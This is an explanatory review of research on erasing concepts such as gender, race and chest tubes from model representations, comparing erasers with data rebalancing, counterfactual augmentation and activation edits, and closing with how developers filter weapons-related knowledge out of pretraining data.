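He and colleagues tested both erasers on images, in a setting where an organisation shares a model's representations instead of the original images. The most realistic test used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. The two were strongly correlated, with a collapsed lung in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of those without. Predicting the tube from the diagnosis alone gives an AUROC of 0.886, which He and colleagues call the imputation ceiling.

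The table shows results for RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. Unless otherwise noted, the attacker is a linear model or a small neural network, whichever did better on validation data.

| AUROC on new patients | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the tube without knowing the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Finding the tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
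| The same, with a linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung with a linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung with a neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE passed two common checks, but an attacker who saw the erased representations and knew the diagnosis could still often tell which patients had a tube. In the first check, a linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit the eraser scored exactly 0.5, as LEACE guarantees. In the second, the attacker who saw only the erased representations scored 0.804, below the imputation ceiling. This overall score can stay below the ceiling even when the representations reveal more than the diagnosis, because only about a fifth of its comparisons are between patients with the same diagnosis.

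LEACE also did much more harm to the linear classifier, particularly for patients with a treated collapsed lung. The classifier ranked an image of a treated collapsed lung above an image with neither condition about 95% of the time before erasure, but only about 61% of the time after LEACE. TC-LEACE recovered 76% of the overall loss. Some of that recovery came from keeping the tube as a legitimate clue to the diagnosis, but TC-LEACE also did better than LEACE on images without a tube.

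A developer can estimate this kind of loss before erasing anything. If the task is equally easy in both concept groups, global guardedness multiplies the distance between task labels by 1 − β for comparisons that follow the correlation and by 1 + β for comparisons that go against it. In the worked example, a distance of 2 becomes 1 in the first case and 3 in the second. For the X-rays, a version of this calculation predicted a loss of 0.146 from comparisons across the two groups, and the actual loss was 0.128.

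The results were more mixed across 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where He and colleagues used four general image models: CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE. After LEACE, attackers who knew the task attribute scored between 0.860 and 0.900 on average, depending on the model, and 91.5% to 97.3% of the original conditional leakage remained.

The theorem accounts for little of that leakage. A neural network that wasn't given the task attribute scored about as well, 0.863 to 0.903, because LEACE doesn't protect against nonlinear attackers. The linear leakage that the theorem predicts was smaller. With CLIP, a linear attacker given the task attribute averaged 0.579 over all pairs and 0.619 over the most strongly correlated third of pairs.

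TC-LEACE's advantage also depended on the correlation. In the most strongly correlated third of pairs, it removed about two thirds of the linear classifier's loss from comparisons across groups. In the least correlated third, it did very slightly worse than LEACE. In the planned test across all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

TC-LEACE therefore does not help with the nonlinear problem. It also needs enough examples of every combination. Only 170 of the X-rays showed a tube without a collapsed lung, and about 100 of these were available to estimate one of the two directions in a 768-dimensional space. This shortage probably explains why the linear attacker did slightly better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE. When He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the same representations they released, linear attackers scored 0.564 and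 0.530 within the two diagnoses after LEACE, but 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE.

Whether TC-LEACE is suitable also depends on the developer's aim. It is designed to preserve the correlation between gender and the task label, so it suits a developer who accepts whatever the label reveals about gender and wants to hide the rest, but not one who wants decisions to be uncorrelated with gender.

One other defence predicts each representation from the concept label and subtracts the prediction. It raised the neural-network attacker's score among patients with the same diagnosis by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with no erasure. A variation on the worked example shows how this can happen. If the representation is only W, it reveals nothing about Z beyond W. The best prediction of W from Z is Z/2, and subtracting it leaves W − Z/2, from which anyone who knows W can work out Z.

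### When removing one feature strengthens another

So far the model has stayed fixed. If a developer retrains it without the unwanted feature, the model may rely more on other features.

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, analyse this in linear models with more features than training examples. Some features, which they call core features, fully determine the target. A spurious feature correlates with the target but adds no information, because it is a combination of core features. Removing it can still do harm because, with so few examples, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and the feature affects which of them training selects.

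Khani and Liang assume that training selects the weights with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent does in simple cases. This favours spreading weight over several features that can do the same job. In their example with two spurious features, the target and the features are

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂, s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃

and the only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = z₃ = 0. This gives s₁ = s₂ = 1 and y = 2. Any weights on z₁, s₁ and s₂ that add up to 2 fit it.

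| Features available | Learned weights | Equivalent formula in z₁, z₂ and z₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Core features, s₁ and s₂ | 2/3 each on z₁, s₁ and s₂ | 2z₁ − 2z₂ − 2z₃ |
| Core features and s₁ | 1 each on z₁ and s₁ | 2z₁ − 3z₂ |
| Core features only | 2 on z₁ | 2z₁ |

Removing s₂ raises the weight on s₁, the remaining spurious feature, from 2/3 to 1, which makes the model 50% more sensitive to it. The removal also makes the model worse for groups that differ mainly in z₂, because the implied weight on z₂ moves from −2 to −3, further from its true value of 2. It helps for groups that differ mainly in z₃, because the implied weight on z₃ moves from −2 to 0.

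Removing every spurious feature can hurt too. If s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃ had been the only spurious feature, the model would have put weight 1 on both z₁ and s, giving 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The weight on z₂ is then exactly right, by luck. Without s, the model ignores z₂. Khani and Liang show that whether removal helps depends on how the core features vary in the training and test data, and not only on how the spurious feature relates to the target. Removal can therefore hurt even when the data is balanced so that the spurious feature and the target are independent.

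They found similar effects in a small neural network trained on 1,000 CelebA photographs to predict whether someone is wearing lipstick. The spurious feature was whether the person wore earrings, which the full model received as an extra input.

| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy with earring feature | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
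| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Overall accuracy fell only slightly, and the group that had done worst gained a great deal. These results therefore give little reason to keep spurious features, but they show that an average can hide large changes in opposite directions. In a separate test on detecting toxic comments, removing identity terms lowered accuracy by 40 points on toxic comments containing the word "gay" and raised it by 19 points on non-toxic comments containing the word.

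Removing hair colour made the model rely slightly more on earrings. Khani and Liang compared a model that received both features with one that received only earrings. When they set the earring feature to whichever value was worse for each photograph, accuracy fell by 15.4 points in the first model and 16.8 in the second. Accuracy on people wearing only earrings was 37.0% in the first model and 33.3% in the second.

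Removing a feature reduces accuracy less when there is more training data, because the data leave fewer directions unconstrained. Khani and Liang also propose a remedy that uses unlabelled data. The full model labels 50,000 extra photographs, and a new model learns from those labels without using the earring feature. Accuracy rises to 83.2%, close to the full model's 83.5%.

In the linear theory, this works by rebuilding the spurious feature from its proxies. The new model puts no weight on s, but it learns the combination of core features that equals s and makes exactly the same predictions as the full model. It passes a test that changes s and holds the core features fixed. Its decisions on natural examples are nevertheless identical to those of the model that used s. Developers who want protection from a missing or corrupted input may be satisfied with that, but those who object to the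 decisions themselves have gained nothing. (Traits can also pass from one language model to another through training data that look clean.)

### Cues that spread through an image classifier

Even without retraining, a concept can survive removal by moving to another part of the network. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, traced this in image classifiers, mainly using two datasets, Waterbirds (birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds) and UrbanCars (cars shown with a background and a nearby object). In the training data, the background in both datasets and the nearby object in UrbanCars each match the correct answer 95% of the time.

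Wang and Lu ran each classifier on an image and on a copy without the cue, such as the same bird on the opposite kind of background. They replaced the activations at the cue's original location with those from the copy, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the cue's effect on the prediction this undid.

In early layers, the replacement undid most of the effect. In later layers, the difference between the two runs spread beyond the cue's location, and eventually replacing the original location undid little of the effect. Wang and Lu call this stage evidence lock-in and define it as three consecutive layers at which the replacement undoes at most 20% of the effect. It occurred in 86% to 93% of the cases they analysed, typically 57% to 66% of the way through the network.

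The paper's subtitle, which says that classifiers keep using visual cues after they are removed, needs qualifying because the cue is still in the picture when processing begins. Wang and Lu remove it only from its original place in a later layer, after other parts of the network have received information about it. In one of the two architectures, a vision transformer, these parts include a summary vector that collects information from the whole image and that the replacement doesn't change. Replacing a larger area delayed lock-in but didn't eliminate it. The analysis also excludes images in which the cue initially had little effect on the prediction.

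The most relevant result for erasure comes from a comparison with LEACE. Wang and Lu fitted LEACE at one layer, using data balanced by both task and cue, and applied it to the whole layer. They then trained a linear probe near the end of the network and measured how far the final prediction was from the one for the cue-free image. On this scale, 1 is the original distance and 0 is a perfect match.

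| Intervention | Probe accuracy for the cue (chance is 50%) | Remaining distance from cue-free prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 1.00 |
| LEACE on the whole layer | 50.4% | 0.27 |
| Evidence Reset | 53.7% | 0.16 |

Evidence Reset, Wang and Lu's own method, picks a layer before lock-in for each image and reconstructs the activations there as they would be without the cue. It left the cue slightly easier to read than LEACE did, but brought the prediction closer to the cue-free one. The 0.27 that remained after LEACE isn't purely the cue's influence, because any damage LEACE does to other information also moves the prediction. LEACE did lower accuracy on images where the cue agreed with the answer, from 98.2% to 95.4%. Still, a probe at chance clearly did not mean that the prediction matched what it would have been without the cue.

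A small version of the shift that Khani and Liang describe also appeared on UrbanCars, though the classifier's weights never changed. Correcting for the background raised the nearby object's remaining effect from 1.00 to 1.05, and correcting for the object raised the background's to 1.04. In 11.8% of the single-cue corrections, the other cue's effect grew by more than 0.05. Correcting for both cues in turn, background first, raised accuracy on the worst-performing group to 80.1%, compared with 68.1% for the background alone and 65.8% for the object alone.

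### What an audit has to measure

An audit of an erased representation should give the attacker the task label and report the attacker's score within each label, because an average over labels can hide leakage that occurs in only one of them. He and colleagues recommend using nonlinear attackers and publishing the imputation ceiling alongside the attackers' scores. A score above the ceiling proves conditional leakage, but a score below it does not rule it out.

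*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) similarly trains a separate linear probe for each task class, and also finds that low leakage overall does not generally mean low leakage within classes. Few erasure results include such a test. For example, Simai and colleagues checked their autoencoder on the biographies with three further kinds of nonlinear probe. All three predicted gender with accuracy within 0.6 to 3.1 points of the accuracy from always guessing the more common gender. But these figures pool all the occupations, so they don't show how well someone who knows a person's occupation could infer their gender.

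Measuring reliance also requires looking at outputs. If a version of the input without the cue exists, the auditor can compare the edited model's predictions for the two versions. The auditor should also vary the other known cues, before and after the edit, to see whether the model now depends on them more. If anyone retrains the layers above the edit, the auditor has to repeat these tests, because networks can learn to bypass an edit during fine-tuning.

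The audit also needs to check what else the edit removed. Avitan and colleagues do this on CelebA by testing how well the edited representation still predicts the five attributes most correlated with the erased one and the five least correlated. If prediction gets much worse for the first set but only slightly worse for the second, that suggests the method removes whatever correlates with the concept. Some decline on the first set may be unavoidable, though, because those attributes are partial proxies for the erased one.

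## Rebalancing training data, compared with erasure

An erased concept comes back because it correlates with the task, and some data methods remove that correlation. For example, the developer can leave gender in the biographies but change the training set until gender no longer helps predict the job. Training then stops rewarding the model for using gender.

### Balancing a table of counts

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 biographies of nurses and surgeons, half of them women. A classifier that knew only a person's gender would do well, because 70% of the women are nurses but only 10% of the men. Joint balancing gives each biography the weight

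P(job) × P(gender) / P(job and gender)

Each example's weight is the share its group would have if job and gender were independent, divided by the share the group actually has. For male nurses the weight is 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.05 = 4, so each of them counts four times.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 350 × 4/7 = 200 | 50 × 4 = 200 |
| Surgeons | 150 × 2 = 300 | 450 × 2/3 = 300 |

After weighting, 40% of the women and 40% of the men are nurses, so gender alone no longer predicts the job. Developers can get the same effect by discarding surplus examples or repeating rare ones. Equalising only the total numbers of nurses and surgeons would not remove the link between gender and job, because 87.5% of the nurses and 25% of the surgeons would still be women.

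Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, tried joint balancing on a simple image task. A network was trained to classify handwritten digits as smaller or larger than 5, and each image had red or blue noise at the top that correlated strongly with the answer. Ordinary training gave 71.7% accuracy on test images without the correlation, and 38.0% on the worst combination of digit class and colour. Balancing raised these figures to 88.0% and 83.6%. A classifier could recover the noise colour from the network's representation with 99.6% accuracy after ordinary training, but with only 48.6% after balancing, where chance is 50%.

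### Adding swapped copies

Counterfactual augmentation adds a copy of every biography with the gendered words swapped, such as "he" for "she", and the job label unchanged. The 1,000 biographies become 2,000, with 400 nurses and 600 surgeons of each gender. The developer needs a list of word pairs but no gender labels. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) also describes a version that trains only on the swapped copies, and another that swaps the words in randomly selected texts without adding any texts.

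Balancing and augmentation affect proxies differently. Suppose one woman in ten mentions a women's college, whatever her job, and no man does, so that 35 nurses and 15 surgeons mention it. Balancing changes these counts to 20 and 30, so 40% of the people who mention the college are nurses, as in the rest of the data. Swapping pronouns leaves the college in both copies of each biography, so 70% of the biographies that mention it still belong to nurses, and a classifier can keep using it. Balancing removes the correlation completely in this example only because mentioning the college depends on gender alone.

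Swapped text can also be unnatural, which harms a language model trained on it. Parihar and colleagues measured this with StereoSet, a benchmark of sentences with stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and meaningless completions. BERT ranked meaningful completions above meaningless ones 79.9% of the time before augmentation and 68.4% afterwards. They then had a larger model rewrite the swapped sentences with more context, and discarded the 30% for which BERT's predictions were most uncertain. With this training data, the figure was 78.7%. BERT ranked stereotyped completions above anti-stereotyped ones 60.0% of the time before augmentation, 58.6% after plain swapping and 57.8% after rewriting and filtering, where 50% is neutral.

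### When a balanced table is not enough

Balancing addresses only the variables it includes. When Schrouff and colleagues added a green cross whose position also correlated with the digit, but balanced only the noise colour, the network reached 76.9% accuracy on its training distribution. Without the correlations, accuracy fell to 64.7%, and to 55.5% in the worst group. Balancing one cue left the other available, as also happened when Khani and Liang removed spurious features.

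A concept's effect on the input can also depend on the label. In another test, the noise was one colour when the digit class and the concept were both 0, and another colour otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, the first colour always means class 0, and the second makes class 1 twice as likely as class 0. The colour therefore predicts the digit even though the concept alone does not. After balancing, the network's accuracy in the worst group was zero.

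Balancing can even create a correlation, here between site and quality. Suppose two websites publish equal numbers of reviews, half of them good and half bad. Readers of site A vote 50% of the good reviews and 10% of the bad ones helpful, while readers of site B vote 90% and 50% helpful. Balancing the data so that helpful votes are equally common on both sites gives extra weight to helpful reviews from A, which are mostly good, and to unhelpful reviews from B, which are mostly bad. In the weighted data, about 60% of A's reviews and 40% of B's are good. A developer who then forces predictions to be independent of the site will remove real information about quality.

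Schrouff and colleagues found this problem with Amazon reviews to which they had added an artificial marker. On the original data, a training penalty that pushed predictions towards independence from the marker made accuracy stable however strongly the marker correlated with the votes. On balanced data, moderate penalties made accuracy less stable and generally lower. Their penalty acts during training, but an eraser that aims for overall independence should have the same problem on balanced data.

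On real photographs, balancing the training data only partly solved the problem. Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to detect blond hair in CelebA, where about half of the women but only 7% of the men are blond. On a balanced test set, balanced training raised accuracy in the worst group from 31.4% to 67.4%, and reduced how accurately gender could be read from the representation, from 86.8% to 70.9%. Without balancing, a penalty for dependence on gender among people with the same hair label almost eliminated the difference in error rates between men and women. But errors remained common, and accuracy in the worst group was only 14.6%.

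### Features that the task needs

In these examples the concept has no bearing on the correct answer. Many features that developers distrust do have a bearing on it. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate the two cases with a pair of probabilities, each averaged over contexts:

- The **probability of necessity** is the chance that the label would change if the feature changed, among examples that have both the feature and the label.
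- The **probability of sufficiency** is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, among examples that have neither.

Under one definition, a feature is spurious if it is not fully sufficient to determine the label. A spurious feature with low necessity is irrelevant, like a director's name in a film review. One with high necessity matters in combination with other features. For example, deleting "not" from "the film is not good" reverses the verdict, but the word doesn't make a review negative by itself.

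Joshi and colleagues demonstrate the difference with sequences of ten integers. In one task, the label is 1 if the first two integers are equal, so whether the sequence contains a 2 is irrelevant. In the other, the label is 1 if either the first two integers are equal or the sequence contains a 2, but not both. If each condition is true half the time, independently of the other, the presence of a 2 is uncorrelated with the label, but it is impossible to predict the label better than chance without knowing whether there is a 2.

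They trained small networks on both tasks while varying the correlation between the 2 and the label. When the 2 was irrelevant, it became harder to read from the representation as the correlation weakened. When it was necessary, it stayed easy to read even with no correlation.

The same contrast appeared in MultiNLI, a dataset for judging whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. For the irrelevant feature, Joshi and colleagues added "!!" to a quarter of the hypotheses, 90% of which were labeled "neutral". The necessary feature was word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis. Overlap often accompanies a valid inference, but "the doctor paid the actor" doesn't follow from "the actor paid the doctor".

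They fine-tuned a language model, RoBERTa-large, on data balanced for each feature, then applied INLP. Erasing the punctuation had little effect on accuracy. Erasing overlap took about 300 rounds, and accuracy then dropped sharply on pairs with high overlap in which the hypothesis does not follow. A model that relies too much on overlap already does worst on these pairs. Some of the drop may have occurred because so many rounds of INLP also removed other information, and repeating the test with LEACE would help show how much.

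Balancing generally helps with necessary features too, but it does so by giving rare combinations more influence during training, so the model learns them better. The model's predictions still depend on the feature. A model trained only on high-overlap pairs, with equal numbers of each label, did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially when the hypothesis followed from the premise. Those pairs often require outside knowledge, such as the fact that northern Canada is cold. In the same test with punctuation, accuracy hardly varied between the groups.

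Necessary features also can't be tested for reliance by simply changing them and checking whether the output changes, because changing "not" should change the output. A tester has to keep the feature and vary the rest of the sentence, which may introduce new difficulties. For example, on pairs with high word overlap where the hypothesis does not follow from the premise, RoBERTa-large scored 93.6% on examples from MultiNLI but 56.2% on examples from HANS, a test set that uses grammatical constructions rare in MultiNLI.

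### Why a repaired model can encode more of the concept

A year earlier, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, had reported a result that looks like a failure of data methods. They fine-tuned BERT on language inference and fact-checking with several methods that make training focus less on examples a shortcut can solve. A deliberately weak model first learns the shortcut. In one method, the main model's training then gives each example the weight

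(1 − p)^γ

where p is the probability that the weak model assigns to the correct answer, and a larger γ makes the correction stronger. With γ = 2, an example with p = 0.9 has a weight of 0.01, and one with p = 0.3 has a weight of 0.49.

The table shows results for BERT on MultiNLI. The readability score measures how far a linear probe can compress the list of overlap labels, so a higher score means overlap is easier to read.

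| Training | Readability of overlap | Accuracy on misleading HANS pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1.9 | not applicable |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| Weak model combined with main model | 3.6 | 63.5% |
| Weighting by (1 − p)^γ | 4.8 | 75.3% |

Mendelson and Belinkov found that models that better resisted a shortcut also tended to encode it more readably. Robustness and readability were positively correlated in six of seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, though each correlation came from only six to eight models. Increasing γ also made the shortcut more readable. On another inference dataset, however, two methods improved robustness while making overlap slightly harder to read.

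A plausible explanation from Joshi and colleagues is that overlap is necessary, so a model still has to represent it to combine it correctly with other features. In their tests, discarding surplus examples lowered the readability of the irrelevant punctuation from 47.6 to 10.2 but barely changed that of overlap, from 3.5 to 3.6. The explanation is incomplete, because two reweighting methods left even the punctuation about as readable as before, at 42.9 and 48.5.

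A probe's score alone therefore can't show whether a data intervention worked. The score can be high whether the model uses the concept properly or misuses it, and only behavioural tests can distinguish the two. The score is still relevant to later retraining, because most of the reliance that Orgad and colleagues had removed by balancing the data returned when they retrained the last layer.

### Direct comparisons

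Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) published the first broad comparison, *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*. They compared augmentation with INLP and SentenceDebias on language models that are now old. For augmentation, they trained the models further on Wikipedia sentences with swapped words. SentenceDebias takes pairs of sentences that differ only in a word such as "he" or "she", finds the main directions in which their representations vary, and subtracts those directions.

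The scores below measure associations in representations, such as whether female words are closer to "family" than male words are. Zero means no measured association.

| Model and concept | Before | Augmentation | INLP | SentenceDebias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gender | 0.620 | 0.722 | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| BERT, race | 0.620 | 0.569 | 0.639 | 0.612 |
| BERT, religion | 0.492 | 0.339 | 0.460 | 0.439 |
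| GPT-2, gender | 0.113 | 0.480 | 0.119 | 0.251 |
| GPT-2, race | 0.448 | 0.139 | 0.447 | 0.421 |
| GPT-2, religion | 0.376 | 0.138 | 0.375 | 0.547 |

Erasure did better on gender, and augmentation did better on race and religion. But GPT-2 had shown no significant gender bias on the test before debiasing, which Meade and colleagues took as a reason to doubt the test. They also found that better bias scores often came with worse language modelling, which made it hard to tell whether a method had reduced bias.

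In an extreme case from Parihar and colleagues' comparison, BERT preferred stereotyped completions 49.2% of the time after INLP, which is almost exactly neutral. But it preferred meaningful completions to meaningless ones only 50.3% of the time, so its choices were nearly random. Meade and colleagues found that their own combination of BERT and INLP preferred stereotyped completions 57.3% of the time, so the implementation evidently matters a great deal.

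Comparing the methods on actual predictions is more informative. Zhu, Stureborg and Fain (2023), in *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models*, applied augmentation and INLP to the biographies. The gender gap in the table combines the gaps in all 28 occupations.

| | Original | Augmentation | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.89% | 79.79% | 78.14% |
| Gender gap (points) | 15.65 | 14.15 | 12.11 |
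| Women recognised correctly | 80.58% | 80.56% | 78.90% |
| Men recognised correctly | 78.70% | 78.51% | 76.77% |
| Occupations with a wider gap | – | 39% | 14% |

INLP reduced the gap more than twice as much as augmentation did, and more evenly across occupations, but it lowered accuracy far more and left both women and men worse off. Zhu and colleagues argue that a method should not count as fair if it achieves equality by serving the disadvantaged group worse. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because they used BERT to tokenise the biographies only for INLP. It also leaves out joint balancing and LEACE.

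### Race and gender in hiring decisions

For a large language model that already exists, retraining may be impractical, which makes editing its activations attractive. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks edited the representations of race and gender in four open-weight models while they screened résumés. At each layer, they computed the difference between average activations for two groups, such as texts with Black-associated and White-associated names. After rescaling, this gave a direction u of length 1. They then replaced every activation v with

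v − (u·v − b) u

where b is halfway between the two groups' average positions along u. Every input therefore ends up at the same midpoint in that direction.

Differences in interview rates had reached 12% before the edit, which lowered them to below 2.5% in every test, and usually below 1%. The researchers found the directions using a separate set of synthetic decision problems, so they needed no labelled résumés. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points for two of the models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for two versions of Gemma 3. Setting u·v to zero instead of the midpoint made the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

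The edit also reduced bias when the résumés indicated race indirectly. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of the alumni network of either a historically Black college such as Howard or a mostly White university such as Georgetown. The models favoured the candidates from Black colleges. Editing along directions computed from names removed most of this bias, which suggests that the models were inferring race from the college and representing it in a similar way. However, the study compares editing only with prompts that ask for fair treatment, not with retraining on balanced data.

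Editing the representation has worked less reliably elsewhere. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, trained a search procedure to find where Gemma 2B represented race in simulated university admissions, and it identified 500 of the 2,048 dimensions. Replacing the values in those dimensions with their average across races lowered a measure of unequal decisions by 57%. The same method lowered it by 38% in hiring, but deleting the hiring dimensions made the model reject every applicant.

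The dimensions found for admissions also reduced bias in hiring, but when the same applicant's details appeared as a bulleted list, the edit did not work and the model rejected almost all applicants. When the prompt stated race explicitly, the edit reduced bias, but no better than averaging the entire representation across applicants. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and edited one direction per concept at every layer, while Nguyen and Tan edited hundreds of dimensions at a single layer. Either difference might explain why one edit worked better than the other on new prompts.

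### Swaps that leave the proxies in place

Weaknesses in the examples used to build an edit carry over to the edit itself. In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) compared two ways of building such examples from medical and criminal-justice records. One method changed only the race field, while the other used a language model to also change other details that might plausibly have differed, such as a defendant's number of earlier offences. They then used the difference in activations between the original and altered records to shift the predictions of TabPFN, a model for tabular data.

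At the main strength tested, the vectors from simple flips lowered the effect of race on predicted probabilities by 0.089 to 0.154 in three of four tests, but raised it by 0.165 in the fourth, on criminal records. Anderson and colleagues suspect that the correlated fields, which the flips left unchanged, caused the increase. The vectors from the fuller rewrites lowered the effect in all four tests, though by only 0.018 to 0.088. They reduced accuracy by at most 2 points, compared with up to 5.5 for the vectors from flips.

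Most of the improvement was in what Anderson and colleagues call the direct effect of race, while the indirect effect often stayed the same or rose slightly. They interpret the indirect effect as the influence of features correlated with race, but their calculation separates influence that passes through the edited layer from influence that bypasses it, so it is weak evidence about those features. The better rewrites also depend on the language model's assumptions about what race causes. The researchers discarded between 23% and 32% of them because they conflicted with causal relationships estimated from the data.

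### Missing labels and rare groups

Joint balancing needs a concept label for every training example, whereas erasure needs labels only for the examples used to fit the edit. Those examples can come from another dataset, as in the hiring study. If nobody has labelled the concept, a weak model can sometimes find it. Several of the methods Mendelson and Belinkov tested used a very small language model that wasn't given a list of shortcuts, and the most robust models on MultiNLI came from this group. This works only for concepts that a weak model picks up easily, and the developer can't be sure which concept the weak model has found.

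Another option is to use text that people write about themselves to determine what to erase. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) tests this on Llama 3.1 8B with data from four question-and-answer communities. The stronger of two erasure methods narrowed the gap associated with users' display names in all four, for example from 4.5 to 1.5 points on Stack Overflow, but lowered scores on the main task by 1.3 to 2.2 points. Results for gender were less consistent. The gap narrowed from 13.8 to 9.6 points in the English-language community, but a gap of 3.4 points appeared on Stack Overflow, where there had been none.

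Balancing is most difficult when some combinations are rare. In the table of nurses and surgeons, discarding biographies until all groups are the same size leaves 50 per group, or 200 of the original 1,000. Weighting keeps all 1,000 but counts the 50 male nurses as 200, so any peculiarity of those 50 has four times the influence. Adding concepts makes the groups smaller still. With 28 occupations, two genders and four racial categories, there are 224 groups.

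If the data contain no biographies of male nurses, reweighting cannot add them. Augmentation can, but only by changing the pronouns in women's biographies. LEACE can still be fitted, because it needs only examples of each gender, but gender and job are then so strongly correlated that erasing gender also removes much of the information about job.

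## Filtering dangerous knowledge out of pretraining data

The usual way to change the data when the unwanted concept is dangerous knowledge is to filter it out, not balance it. Balancing leaves a concept in the data and changes only what it correlates with, but a developer may not want the model to learn dangerous knowledge at all. Pretraining also has no task labels to balance against, because the model learns to predict text.

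### Building a filter

A developer first defines the forget domain, which requires deciding many borderline cases, such as whether a textbook chapter on how viruses enter cells counts as dangerous. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

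The next step is to collect labelled examples. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for testing their classifiers, so they generated some. A language model answered harmless chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and a version that doesn't refuse requests answered questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of weapons-related knowledge.

The developer then needs a classifier that scores how likely each document is to belong to the forget domain. Chen and colleagues tried several kinds. The one that used the least compute counted the names of dangerous items, and the one that used the most gave a large language model a written policy and asked whether the document violated it. Another compared two language models, one of which specialised in CBRN text, and flagged documents that the specialised model predicted much better than the other did.

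A pretraining dataset can contain hundreds of millions of documents, so the choice of classifier depends partly on how much computing power it needs. Chen and colleagues considered the large model too slow and compute-intensive to run on every document, so they used a much smaller one that they had fine-tuned on labelled examples. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* saved computing power by sending only documents with certain keywords to the classifier.

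Finally, the developer chooses a threshold, removes every document that scores above it, and trains a new model from scratch, because an existing model may already have learned from the removed text. To measure the effect of filtering, Chen and colleagues trained a second model on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples.

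### Precision, recall and the threshold

A filter's recall is the share of dangerous documents that it removes, and its precision is the share of removed documents that are dangerous. A filter with low recall leaves dangerous text in the data, while one with low precision removes useful text.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000 are dangerous. Lowering the threshold might have these effects:

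| Threshold | Documents removed | Recall | Precision | Dangerous documents left | Harmless documents lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 80% | 80% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Medium | 25,000 | 95% | 38% | 500 | 15,500 |
| Low | 99,000 | 99% | 10% | 100 | 89,100 |

Even the low threshold removes only 9% of the harmless documents, but a classifier tends to make mistakes on subjects close to the one it is meant to filter out. If all the harmless documents removed came from a set of 100,000 about ordinary biology, the high threshold would remove 2% of that set and the low threshold 89%.

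Researchers often combine precision P and recall R into a single number, the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The three thresholds have F1 scores of 0.80, 0.54 and 0.18. The threshold with the highest score leaves the largest amount of dangerous text in the data. F1 weights precision and recall equally, which may not be what a developer wants if the remaining text could help someone make a weapon.

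Precision also depends on how common dangerous documents are. A classifier that catches 95% of dangerous documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones has a precision of 99% on a test set with equal numbers of each. On the dataset above, it would flag 9,500 dangerous documents and 9,900 harmless ones, so its precision would be 49%.

Chen and colleagues found that test scores can be misleading in other ways. The prompted large model had the best F1 score on their synthetic documents, 0.96, compared with 0.94 for the small fine-tuned model. But when they added the large model as a second step after the small one, the combined filter slightly increased accuracy on WMDP. They suspect this happened because real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

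The small model worked better alone. At the selected threshold, filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed a third of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Tests of general knowledge, science, code and prose showed no significant drop. However, the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, so the experiment is weak evidence about models that know a great deal about weapons.

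### Medicine as a stand-in

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, avoided this problem by filtering out medicine, which even fairly small models can learn. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology. They counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology, virology and immunology as medicine, but not epidemiology, psychiatry or non-medical genetics.

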